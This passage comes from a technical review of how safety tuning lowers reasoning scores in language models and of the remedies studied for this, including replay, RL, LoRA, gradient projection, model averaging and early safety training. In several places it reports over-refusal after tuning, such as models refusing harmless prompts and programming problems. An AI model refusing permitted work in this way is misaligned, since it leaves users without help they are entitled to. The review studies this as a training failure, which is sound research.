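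Refusals follow an even stronger pattern, because nearly every harmful request gets a similar response. If the same mechanism applies, refusal training could hide a reasoning skill without erasing it, and more refusal training wouldn't bring it back. This is an extrapolation from experiments on recalling short facts, whereas a mathematical solution can take thousands of tokens, and a slight shift at each one could derail the solution.

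### Recovery through further training

The recovery test is harder to interpret for reasoning than for facts. Practising half of a set of algebra problems also teaches a model to solve the other half, so a high score after retraining might reflect new learning.

To test whether a safety-tuned model has lost its reasoning skill or only stopped using it, an experimenter could give the same RL training to a copy of that model and to an earlier version that had not yet learned to reason. Suppose 50 steps raise the safety-tuned model's accuracy on reasoning problems from 50% to 78%, but raise the earlier model's only from 40% to 45%. The safety-tuned model's much faster progress, which psychologists would call "savings", would suggest that most of its skill had survived. If both improved at a similar rate, the safety-tuned model would probably be relearning the skill. The training would use only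 ordinary reasoning problems. Such training often weakens safe behaviour, so the retrained copy would not be ready for release.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) showed in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* that RL can raise scores even after very poor SFT. They put errors into worked solutions to GSM8K problems, trained OLMo-2-1B on the corrupted solutions, and then ran RL with correct answers. They tried 361 combinations of error type, error position, share of corrupted examples, and whether the working, the final answer or both were wrong. Their main measure was pass@2.

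| SFT data | Pass@2 after SFT (%) | Pass@2 after SFT and RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 43.6 | 60.7 |
| Entirely corrupted GSM8K solutions (average) | 13.8 | About 60 |
| Eight simple sums with wrong answers | Not given | 69.3 |
| None | No SFT | 35.0 |

After SFT alone, the worst corrupted run scored 43.6 points below the run trained on correct solutions. After RL, the largest such gap was 1.8 points. Across all runs, the score after SFT was almost uncorrelated with the score after RL, so a low score after SFT was a poor predictor of what the model could reach with more training.

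The errors also show how a model can fail without having learned bad mathematics. On average, SFT did the most damage when the working was correct and only the final answer was wrong. In one of the best runs, the model had seen only eight sums, such as "655 + 115 = 26", before RL. These taught it the fixed answer format that the checker required, but they can't have taught it arithmetic.

The result suggests that reasoning RL after safety tuning could restore a lost score. It doesn't show that a skill had survived, because the corrupted SFT came before any RL, and the 40,000-step RL run was long enough to learn a skill from scratch. To test recovery, researchers could safety-tune a model that had already been through RL, then resume RL and measure how quickly its score returned.

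Some damage from SFT does seem to persist through RL. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model away from the correct answer to one AIME problem until it never gave that answer in 128 attempts. RL did not restore the answer. When they also rewarded partial progress, the model learned some of the intermediate steps but still never reached the answer.

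RL can only reinforce a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one. When GRPO samples sixteen answers per question, the chance that at least one is correct is pass@16. This chance is 48% for a problem the model solves in 4% of attempts, 8% for one it solves in 0.5%, and zero for one it never solves. Pass@k after safety tuning would therefore help predict whether ordinary RL could restore the score. Refusal examples don't train a model against correct mathematical solutions, so complete suppression like that in Clay and colleagues' experiment seems unlikely.

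### What RL adds

How easily a skill is lost may depend on what RL added. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about nine points when each had 128 attempts. In another test, RL raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

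Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL makes existing solutions more reliable without creating new reasoning abilities. Yang's later results largely support this. Problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts accounted for a gain of at most 2.1 points after RL, once the reverse cases were subtracted. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model appeared to have solved, and confirmed just 3.5% of these gains.

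Other researchers argue that the limit comes from how developers usually run RL. Clay and colleagues trained an unmodified model on the same AIME problem, which it solved in 3.9% of attempts before training. Rewarding only the right answer raised this to 10.2%, while also rewarding intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. They present this as evidence that RL can teach new behaviour. But a model that succeeds 3.9% of the time has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128), so by Yue and colleagues' measure it could already solve the problem.

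*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) presents a more direct challenge. Models received help from a teacher on problems at or beyond their limits, then trained with RL to consolidate what they had learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose. Much of the gain may come from the teacher, since Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model can widen the range of problems a model solves. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* takes a middle position, in which short RL mainly draws out existing abilities and longer RL can add modest improvements.

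If RL mainly improves reliability, its gains may be easy to disturb. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained directly with RL. On 120 AIME problems, RL raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated solutions with the base model, but substituted the RL model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed only about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, raised accuracy to 13.2%.

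Safety tuning could disrupt a gain that depends on so few choices. DirectRefusal, for instance, trains the model to use one fixed opening, and that habit might carry over to mathematics. But the gain could also survive if refusal training doesn't change those choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

The two views of RL lead to different predictions about a model whose accuracy falls after safety tuning. If RL had only made existing solutions more reliable, pass@256 should stay about the same or even rise, since RL tends to lower it. A short period of reasoning RL should then restore accuracy. The *SRFT* experiment partly fits this account. When SFT followed RL, the model's choices became much less concentrated as its accuracy fell, but only pass@k could show whether the model could still produce the solutions in repeated attempts.

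If RL had created new abilities, they would have less support from pretraining. Safety tuning could then lower pass@256 along with pass@1, and recovery might take nearly as long as the original training.

Losses may also be more lasting in distilled models than in RL-trained ones. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested. A distilled model could therefore lose solutions that its base model rarely or never found. If RL mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, an RL-trained model would have fewer such solutions to lose, even if its ordinary accuracy fell by the same amount.

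## Tests of replay, self-generated data and limits on weight changes

Testing remedies for the safety tax can also help identify its cause. If mixing mathematics problems into safety tuning preserves a model's mathematics score, the loss probably came from training that no longer rewarded mathematics. If limiting weight changes preserves the score instead, unnecessary weight changes are a more likely cause. Either result is weak evidence unless the model also becomes about as safe as one tuned without the remedy, because weakening the safety training also preserves reasoning.

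### Replay

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used replay to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following version of GPT-3. RL on human preferences had lowered the model's scores on public tests of reading comprehension and translation, so the researchers added a term to the objective that rewarded the model for predicting text from its pretraining data. This reduced the declines more than a stronger KL penalty did, but some remained. GPT-3 had learned those abilities from the same kind of text that was replayed, which is often not the case in later uses of replay.

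Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, tested a looser form of replay on ordinary instruction-following models. They tuned each model on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses. In one version they added 12,000 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of questions answered by OpenAI models, and in another they used LoRA on the safety examples alone.

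| Model | Safety tuning | MATH-500 (%) | Successful jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 71.2 | 40.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | All weights, safety data only | 60.4 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | All weights, general data added | 61.4 | 16.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | LoRA, safety data only | 70.2 | 7.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 45.8 | 18.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | All weights, safety data only | 32.6 | 0.05 |
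| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | All weights, general data added | 42.0 | 15.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LoRA, safety data only | 45.6 | 0.45 |

The general data recovered only 1.0 of the 10.8 points Qwen had lost, but 9.4 of the 13.2 Llama had lost. It also made both models much easier to jailbreak, and Llama ended up nearly as vulnerable as before safety tuning.

The general data may mainly have taught Llama when not to refuse. After tuning on safety data alone, its MMLU score fell from 54.5% to 9.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Mou and colleagues read some of the tuned models' answers and found frequent refusals of harmless instructions. After tuning on both safety and general data, Llama scored 63.4%, higher than before any safety tuning. If the model had lost its knowledge of MMLU's 57 subjects, 12,000 assorted examples would be unlikely to restore it.

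Adding general data to safety fine-tuning can itself lower reasoning scores. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, SFT on 10,000 safety examples left Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GPQA score unchanged at 34.2%, but adding 10,000 general examples lowered it to 23.6%. Answers written by other models are off-policy for the model being tuned, so training on them doesn't necessarily reinforce its earlier behavior.

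Sun and colleagues' method, SAVeR², replays the reasoning task by mixing RL reasoning problems into the safety training. Training starts with a short round of SFT on 100 safety examples, which teaches the model to assess a request before answering. In the RL that follows, GPT-4o grades responses to harmful requests on whether the reasoning identifies the risk, whether anything in the response is harmful, whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, and whether it offers useful advice.

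Sun and colleagues removed one component of the method at a time, each time retraining the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. "Safe reasoning" in the table is a combined score for the safety of the chain of thought and the answer. The method also projects gradients, as described below.

| Version | MATH-500 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Safe reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 92.8 | 39.8 | 31.7 |
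| Full method | 93.1 | 33.7 | 78.0 |
| No reasoning problems | 90.6 | 30.1 | 61.9 |
| No gradient projection | 90.6 | 32.5 | 68.7 |
| No penalty for harmful content | 90.6 | 34.3 | 46.1 |
| No reward for consistency | 91.8 | 30.1 | 47.9 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the replayed reasoning problems are vital for preserving general ability. Removing them lowered MATH-500 by 2.5 points (1.4 standard errors) and LiveCodeBench by 3.6 points (0.7 standard errors), but both drops could easily be chance. Removing the penalty for harmful content lowered MATH-500 just as much, and removing the consistency reward lowered LiveCodeBench just as much, although both runs kept the reasoning problems and the projection.

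The run without reasoning problems probably lacked both replay and projection, since it had no reasoning gradient to project against. If so, the effect of replay alone is the difference between that run and the one without projection, which is zero on MATH-500 and four of 166 problems on LiveCodeBench. Including the reasoning problems also raised the safe-reasoning score by 16 points and left resistance to jailbreaks almost unchanged, so this kind of replay didn't reduce safety the way Mou and colleagues found general data did.

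### Self-generated safety data and RL

A developer can instead leave out reasoning problems and have the model write its own safety data. Xie and colleagues had a model reword existing refusals, which recovered 30 of the 39 points lost to DirectRefusal. *ThinkSafe* uses no outside refusals. It instructs the model to refuse harmful requests, keeps the responses that a safety classifier accepts, and tunes the model on them. The paper reports that this made both DeepSeek's distilled models and Qwen3 safer while preserving their reasoning.

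As a model changes during training, the responses it wrote beforehand become less typical of it, and Chen and colleagues found that SFT on such responses can still cause severe forgetting. Self-distillation, the method in Uemura and Suzuki's theory, avoids this mismatch by training on responses the model has just written. In a 2026 paper, Shenfeld and colleagues tested it with worked examples as the hints. They report that models learned new tasks better and forgot much less than with ordinary SFT, but the tasks were new skills and facts, not refusals.

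RL is the other way to train a model on its current responses. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared it with SFT on two reasoning models, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B and Qwen3-8B. For SFT they used three sets of long safety reasoning, STAR-1, SafeChain and R2D-R1. For RL they used only the prompts from STAR-1, and a separate model trained on human preferences scored each response. They also tried CPO, which uses the R2D-R1 data to teach a model to prefer safe reasoning to unsafe reasoning. In the table, "reasoning" is the average score on GPQA Diamond, MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and "refused" is the refusal rate on AIR-Bench, which covers 314 kinds of risk.

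| Safety tuning | Distilled 7B: reasoning (%) | Distilled 7B: refused (%) | Qwen3-8B: reasoning (%) | Qwen3-8B: refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 26 | 67.7 | 40 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 50.6 | 41 | 59.9 | 43 |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 52.0 | 41 | 64.9 | 55 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 52.7 | 25 | 64.7 | 29 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 54.5 | 59 | 68.1 | 51 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 55.9 | 66 | 68.5 | 58 |

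RL produced the safest models and the highest reasoning averages. It lowered only one reasoning score, Qwen3-8B's on GPQA, which fell from 59.5% to 58.3%, a difference of two or three questions.

Jia and colleagues present this as a contrast with SFT, which they say degrades reasoning. Their own results support that for R2D-R1 and SafeChain, but not for STAR-1, which didn't reduce either model's reasoning performance on average. When SFT and RL used the same prompts, RL led by 1.4 points on one model and 0.4 on the other, and both gaps could be due to chance. The choice of safety data made a much larger difference, with an eight-point gap between R2D-R1 and STAR-1 on Qwen3-8B. The CPO results do suggest that the method matters when the data harms reasoning, since CPO reduced reasoning performance less than SFT did on the same R2D-R1 data. But CPO trains on fixed examples, so on-policy data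 can't explain that difference.

They attribute RL's advantage to the model staying more uncertain after words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where it may change course. They made each version of the distilled model follow the same AIME solutions and measured next-token entropy at those words. It was 3.12 before safety tuning, 3.00 after RL and 2.73 after SFT on STAR-1. They argue that SFT narrowed the model's search for solutions and so weakened its reasoning. Yet the SFT model scored 46.9% on AIME 2024, slightly above the untuned model's 46.3%, so the lower entropy did not visibly reduce accuracy on the problems where they measured it.

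To help assess whether familiar text does less harm to reasoning, they also measured how improbable the least likely 60% of tokens in STAR-1 were under each model. These tokens were more predictable for DeepSeek's distilled model than for IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny, as expected, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote STAR-1's reasoning. On AttaQ, a safety test scored from 0 to 1, SFT on STAR-1 raised the distilled model's score by 0.39 and Granite's by only 0.02. Familiar text therefore seems to teach safety better as well, although Granite started out safer and had less room to improve. SafeChain's weak effect on the distilled models had suggested the opposite.

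RL didn't protect reasoning completely in Sun and colleagues' experiments. They trained three distilled models with GRPO and with PPO, an older RL algorithm, using a single reward for safe responses. Average capability scores fell by 2.1 points with either algorithm, compared with 3.7 points after SFT on STAR-1. Both RL and SFT were baselines for a rival method they were promoting, so they had no obvious reason to favor RL. Together with Jia and colleagues' results, this suggests that in distilled models, RL preserves reasoning modestly better than SFT on good data.

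### LoRA

LoRA restricts the form a weight change can take. For each weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W:

new weights = W + (α/r) × B × A

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a setting that scales the change. A matrix with 5,000 rows and 14,000 columns has 70 million weights. With a rank of 1, B has 5,000 numbers and A has 14,000, so LoRA trains only 19,000.

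A low-rank change also affects only some inputs. Suppose A is (3, 4). For an input of (4, −3), A gives 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0, so the layer's output stays the same. Only inputs with some component along (3, 4) produce a different output. If harmful requests have that component and algebra problems don't, the model can learn to refuse without any change to its algebra.

In *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) repeated the harshest experiment from *Safety Tax*, using LoRA to limit weight changes. They tuned DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models on DirectRefusal, either updating all weights for five epochs or using rank-1 LoRA for ten. They then tested the models on mathematics, science and programming, with eight answers per question and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

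Full tuning made the models safe but much worse at reasoning. At 7 billion parameters, the best LoRA checkpoints scored higher than the untuned model on every reasoning test and about 0.03 lower than full tuning on safety, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 14 billion parameters, LoRA matched full tuning on safety but scored slightly lower than the untuned model on every reasoning test. These results appear only in charts. Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared checkpoints from every epoch on the test questions themselves, so choosing the best ones inflates both methods' scores, and LoRA had twice as many checkpoints to choose from.

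This is good evidence that refusal training needn't damage a distilled model's reasoning, even when every example has the same one-line chain of thought. It's weaker evidence that LoRA is the best remedy, because both methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the high rate associated with the largest losses in other studies. Comparing LoRA with full tuning at a tenth of that rate would be fairer.

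#### What LoRA protects

LoRA preserved performance partly by keeping the models willing to answer. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that the fully tuned models would often refuse programming problems. These refusals don't show up with the standard test software, because it starts every response with a line announcing a Python script, which effectively forces the model to write code, so they removed the line. They also suspect that the line explains the oddly low programming scores that Jiang and colleagues reported for models before tuning on SafeChain, since it makes a reasoning model skip its chain of thought. If a fully tuned model can still write working code when given the opening line, much of its programming loss came from refusals. Refusals explain the losses in mathematics less well, because they would have to be implausibly common.

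Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute LoRA's benefit to its low rank. Full fine-tuning spread the changes to most layers over the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions, many more than refusal seems to require. At 14 billion parameters, reasoning scores generally fell as LoRA's rank rose, though barely between ranks 1 and 8. Applying LoRA only to the up-projection matrix in each layer worked at least as well as applying it more widely. So did applying it to only 16 middle layers out of 48, at least for mathematics and science.

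They also prove a result for a simple linear model that first learns an old task and then a new one. Let C be the old-task loss of a model that has learned nothing, let Δ be the number of ranks beyond what the new task needs, and let d be the number of directions over which the old skill is effectively spread. Then, apart from a small remainder,

old-task loss after LoRA ≤ C × Δ / d

If refusing needs rank 1 and the developer uses rank 4, Δ is 3. A complex skill with d = 100 then loses at most 3% of C, but for a simple skill with d = 1.2 the bound exceeds C, so it sets no useful limit. In the same theoretical model, full tuning erases the old task entirely. This overstates the forgetting in real safety tuning, where fully tuned models keep much of their reasoning. The proof assumes that the two tasks' inputs are perpendicular and that training continues until the model converges, whereas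 real tuning stops after minutes or hours.

The theory implies that LoRA should protect reasoning better than simpler skills. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on an ordinary instruction-following model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, and found that LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off. But Mou and colleagues also used ordinary instruction-following models, and LoRA kept their MATH-500 scores within 1.0 point for Qwen and 0.2 for Llama. LoRA may have failed on the 1.5-billion-parameter model because the model was small rather than because its skills were simple.

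LoRA has also failed badly on larger ordinary models. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT and then with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model to prefer one response to another. With LoRA, the score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell from 64.3% to 29.4%, while tuning all the weights lowered it only to 51.9%. Llama's GPQA score fell from 22.9% to 10.3% with LoRA. Guessing would give 25%, so many of its responses probably contained no usable answer. Both LoRA models scored almost perfectly on StrongReject, so they may have learned to refuse too much. LoRA limits how many directions the weights can change in, but not how far they move in those directions.

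#### Is orthogonality the reason?

Mou and colleagues conclude that LoRA preserved mathematics because it puts safety in a separate subspace, where it doesn't interfere with existing abilities. They compared the main input directions of each weight change with those of the original matrix, using a similarity score from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The score was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full tuning. LoRA can't have preserved mathematics by changing the weights less, because in most layers it changed them more than full tuning did.

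Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so LoRA's low score may be no different from chance. The high score for full tuning is more informative, and it agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that SFT mainly changes the strongest patterns in the weights, which RL leaves mostly unchanged.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether the remaining loss in reasoning comes from overlap between the LoRA update and the original weights. Penalizing the overlap during training made little difference. Removing it after training improved the trade-off between safety and reasoning on AIME and GPQA but slightly worsened it on HumanEval, and they had to enlarge the rest of the update to keep the model safe. If overlap were the main cause of the remaining loss, removing it should have helped more consistently.

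### Gradient projection

Gradient projection acts directly on the conflict between gradients that the first-order theory describes.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* applies it to SFT and DPO. The method computes one gradient on about 200 examples of helpful answers and another on about 200 examples that test truthfulness. It then removes the safety gradient's component in the plane spanned by these two. The two gradients change as the model trains, so the method recomputes them every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT.

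With SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, projection recovered 5.7 of the 7.0 points lost on IFEval and gave up 3.1 of the 45.7 points gained on StrongReject. That is a good tradeoff, but IFEval tests instruction following rather than reasoning. SFT without projection hadn't lowered Qwen's score on GPQA, the hardest reasoning test in the main comparison, so projection had no loss to recover there.

In the paper's headline result, adding projection to SFT followed by DPO raises the average gain from 34.0% to 42.7%. The average uses relative changes, so tests with very low scores affect it heavily. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the model scored 3.3% before any safety tuning, 0.5% after tuning without projection, and 3.0% after tuning with it. The 2.5-point difference between the two tuned models accounts for most of the rise in the average, about 7.5 percentage points.

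The ablations are better evidence about the cause. With DPO, the SimpleQA score was 1.6% without projection, 1.9% with projection using only the helpfulness gradient and 3.2% using only the truthfulness gradient. When the method never recomputed its gradients, the score was 1.5%, about the same as without projection. Gradient conflict therefore seems to explain some of the losses, but a developer has to measure it on the ability they want to protect and keep measuring it during training.

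#### SAVeR²

Sun and colleagues remove the conflicting component only when there is one. With *s* for the safety gradient and *g* for the reasoning gradient, the projected safety gradient is

*s* − [min(0, *s* · *g*) / ‖*g*‖²] × *g*

where ‖*g*‖ is the length of *g*. In the earlier example, *s* was (−0.6, 0.8) and *g* was (1, 0). Their inner product is −0.6 and ‖*g*‖² is 1, so the result is (−0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). The first weight, which was the only one that affected reasoning, no longer moves. To first order, the step now lowers the safety loss by 0.64 times the learning rate instead of 1.00, so it makes 36% less progress on safety. If *s* had been (0.6, 0.8), the inner product would have been positive and the formula would have left it alone. The method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* would still have reduced it to (0, 0.8), discarding a change that helped reasoning.

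Heavy projection slows the safety training, so Sun and colleagues also choose which reasoning problems to use. At each step they measure how strongly each candidate problem conflicts with the safety gradient, and keep those that conflict least. This selection may undermine the protection. Suppose one problem has the gradient (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). The safety gradient (−0.6, 0.8) conflicts with the first problem but not the second, so the method keeps the second and projection removes nothing from the safety gradient. The update then harms performance on the first problem as much as it would without projection. A problem left out at one step can return at another, but the rule consistently favours the reasoning least at risk.

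Sun and colleagues describe the method as "effectively eliminating" the safety tax. Their results for DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, before and after tuning, are these:

| Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 30.0 → 33.3 | 79.8 → 77.8 | 13.3 → 13.9 | 65.2 → 72.0 | 41.4 → 40.0 | 45.9 → 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 56.7 → 56.7 | 92.8 → 93.1 | 39.8 → 33.7 | 89.6 → 90.2 | 48.6 → 50.4 | 65.5 → 64.8 |
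| 14 billion | 66.7 → 70.0 | 94.0 → 93.2 | 50.0 → 51.2 | 88.4 → 90.2 | 67.7 → 64.6 | 73.4 → 73.8 |

The averages are close to what a tax of zero would produce, and the safety gains were large. The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%. But it solved ten fewer of the 166 LiveCodeBench problems, a drop of only 1.1 standard errors. The six other safety-tuned versions in the comparison also scored below the untuned model, so either safety tuning tends to hurt this model's programming or the untuned model had a lucky run. The 14-billion-parameter model's 3.1-point fall on MMLU is harder to attribute to chance in the choice of questions, although the 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.8 points on the same test.

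The larger drawback is over-refusal. The untuned 7-billion-parameter model refused an average of 5% of the harmless prompts in three tests. A version trained without harmless requests refused 48%, and a version trained with them refused 22%. The version trained with harmless requests had an average safety score of 96.1% on two tests, compared with 99.0% for the version trained without them. The model's main safety scores match those of the version trained without harmless requests, so the capability scores in the table most likely belong to that version too.

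Sun and colleagues also measured how far the tuned model's token probabilities had moved from the original's. The divergence was high on safety prompts and very low on general ones, as a successful remedy should produce. They report the measurement only as a chart, and even a very low divergence per token can add up to large changes over thousands of tokens.

### Freezing weights and averaging models

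A developer could also protect reasoning by freezing the weights that matter most to it. One way to find them is to compute the Fisher information matrix on reasoning problems. A less strict version lets every weight change but penalizes changes to the important ones more heavily.

Comparing an RL-trained model with its predecessor is little help in choosing which weights to freeze, because RL changes weights in nearly every layer. Xue and Mirzasoleiman came close to testing freezing by restricting LoRA to parts of the model. Although they chose those parts by position rather than by importance to reasoning, training the early or late layers gave a noticeably worse trade-off between safety and reasoning than training the middle ones. Freezing was less promising in Zheng and colleagues' experiment with data about invented people, where freezing the lowest layers restored less than half of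 the lost performance.

Model averaging needs no change to training. The developer takes the weights from before and after tuning and moves each weight part of the way back:

averaged weights = (1 − λ) × old weights + λ × tuned weights

If the old model was at a peak of reasoning performance, small reasoning losses grow with the square of the distance from its weights. Averaging the old and fine-tuned weights equally (λ = 0.5) would then leave a quarter of the reasoning loss. If safety grew in proportion to distance, the model would keep half of its safety gain, so averaging could be worthwhile.

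In their 2023 paper *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues found that, for ordinary language models, averaging the models from before and after RL on human preferences gave the best trade-off among many methods for limiting forgetting. Results for safety tuning are less favourable. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, averaging after SFT recovered 4.4 of the 7.0 points Qwen had lost on IFEval, but gave up 23.8 of the 45.7 points it had gained on StrongReject. Averaging therefore reversed a larger share of the loss than of the gain, but gradient projection recovered more of the loss while giving up much less safety.

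### Safety training before SFT

All these remedies are meant to make late fine-tuning less harmful. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead place safety training between pretraining and SFT, so that reasoning training can come last.

The method starts with about 185,000 safety and general prompts, each with a reference answer. For each prompt, the base model writes a structured document covering the goal, the relevant knowledge, the possible consequences and the best way to respond. It then uses that document to write a chain of thought and an answer. A mathematics problem and an attempt to steal a password go through the same steps. A larger Qwen model discards poor responses, and the base model trains on the rest, about 200 million tokens.

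The method lowered the average success rate of harmful requests from 30.4% to 8.4% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 34.1% to 6.6% for Qwen3-4B and from 25.4% to 4.9% for Qwen3-8B. General scores also rose, from 29.8% to 58.6% in the smallest model. Much of that rise may come from learning to answer questions at all, since the starting models had only been pretrained and the new data included complete answers in a chat format.

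Zhao and colleagues then trained the models on general data with no safety examples or safety rewards, using SFT in one run and GRPO in another. The models kept most of their safety through SFT and much of it through GRPO, and their general scores were comparable to those of models without the early safety training. Ending with reasoning training avoids the risk of safety tuning eroding reasoning skills, but the reasoning training may then erode safety. These results suggest that this second risk is manageable in small models.

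The approach doesn't help a developer who already has a finished reasoning model. A developer who discovers a new kind of jailbreak after release would have to repeat the later training stages or tune the finished model, and tuning it brings back the original problem.

### Remedies compared

The rows below cover different models and tests, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable. All the reasoning models here learned to reason largely by distillation. The only evidence on remedies for models that themselves went through large-scale RL comes from the anchored training of VibeThinker-3B and SAVeR²'s run on the full DeepSeek-R1.

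| Remedy | Evidence | What it preserved | Remaining loss or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General data in the mix | Mou and colleagues, ordinary 7B and 8B models | 1.0 of 10.8 and 9.4 of 13.2 points on MATH-500 | Successful jailbreaks rose from near zero to about 15% |
| Reasoning problems in RL, with gradient projection | Sun and colleagues, distilled 1.5B to 14B models | Average capability within 0.7 points of the original, or above it | 6.0 points on LiveCodeBench at 7B, 3.1 on MMLU at 14B, and frequent over-refusal |
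| Refusals in the model's own words | Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B | 30 of 39 points | 9 points |
| RL instead of SFT | Jia and colleagues, distilled 7B and Qwen3-8B | The whole reasoning average | 1.2 points on GPQA for Qwen3-8B |
| LoRA on one-line refusals | Xue and Mirzasoleiman, distilled 7B and 14B models | All reasoning scores at 7B, most at 14B | Slightly less safety at 7B, a small reasoning loss at 14B |
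| LoRA on safe responses to jailbreaks | Mou and colleagues, ordinary 7B and 8B models | 9.8 of 10.8 and 13.0 of 13.2 points on MATH-500 | Up to 7.8% of jailbreaks succeeded |
| Gradient projection in SFT | *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, ordinary 7B model | 5.7 of 7.0 points on IFEval | 3.1 points of safety |
| Model averaging | *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, ordinary 7B model | 4.4 of 7.0 points on IFEval | 23.8 points of safety |
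| Safety training before SFT | Zhao and colleagues, 1.7B to 8B base models | General scores after later SFT and RL | Some safety lost in later training, and no use for finished models |

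## What developers report about their own training stages

Some developers publish benchmark scores from several points in a model's training. These scores are valuable evidence about skills learned through RL, because many of the models went through far more of it than a university laboratory can afford. But developers usually change several things in each stage, so the difference in scores between two checkpoints reflects their combined effect.

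### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for the finished model and three checkpoints, Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. DeepSeek made Dev1 through SFT on thousands of reasoning examples, then trained it with RL on reasoning problems to produce Dev2. It made Dev3 through SFT on a mixture of reasoning and general examples, and a final round of RL on Dev3 produced R1. The paper also gives scores for R1-Zero, an experimental model trained without SFT.

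| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (%) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (contest rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| SimpleQA, English (%) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
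| SimpleQA, Chinese (%) | 66.4 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |

DeepSeek trained Dev1 and R1-Zero separately from the same base model, so although Dev1 scores 18.9 points lower on AIME in this table, the difference doesn't measure the effect of SFT after RL. DeepSeek also went back to the base model to make Dev3, instead of continuing from Dev2. To carry the reasoning skill over, it sampled many solutions and put the good ones in the new SFT data. Dev3 is therefore closer to a distilled model, and its scores can't show what SFT does to weights that RL has just trained.

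R1's own weights went through only the last round of RL directly, although that round was long, at 1,700 steps.

#### The last stage

The step from Dev3 to R1 is the most useful one here because it continues from the same weights and includes safety training. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers to reasoning problems, helpful and harmless answers to general requests, and chains of thought that stay in one language. Every reasoning score in the table rose, including AIME by 1.7 points and LiveCodeBench by 1.3. Accuracy on the hardest group of LiveCodeBench problems also rose, from 33.2% to 34.4%.

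These gains don't show that the safety rewards did no harm to reasoning. DeepSeek introduced the general requests and their rewards only in the final 400 steps, after 1,300 steps without them. If the AIME score had risen to 82% by step 1,300 and then fallen to 79.8%, the published figures would be the same. A score from step 1,300 would have been far more informative, but the table gives no scores between Dev3 and the finished model. Even that score wouldn't have isolated the effect of safety training, because the last 400 steps still rewarded correct reasoning.

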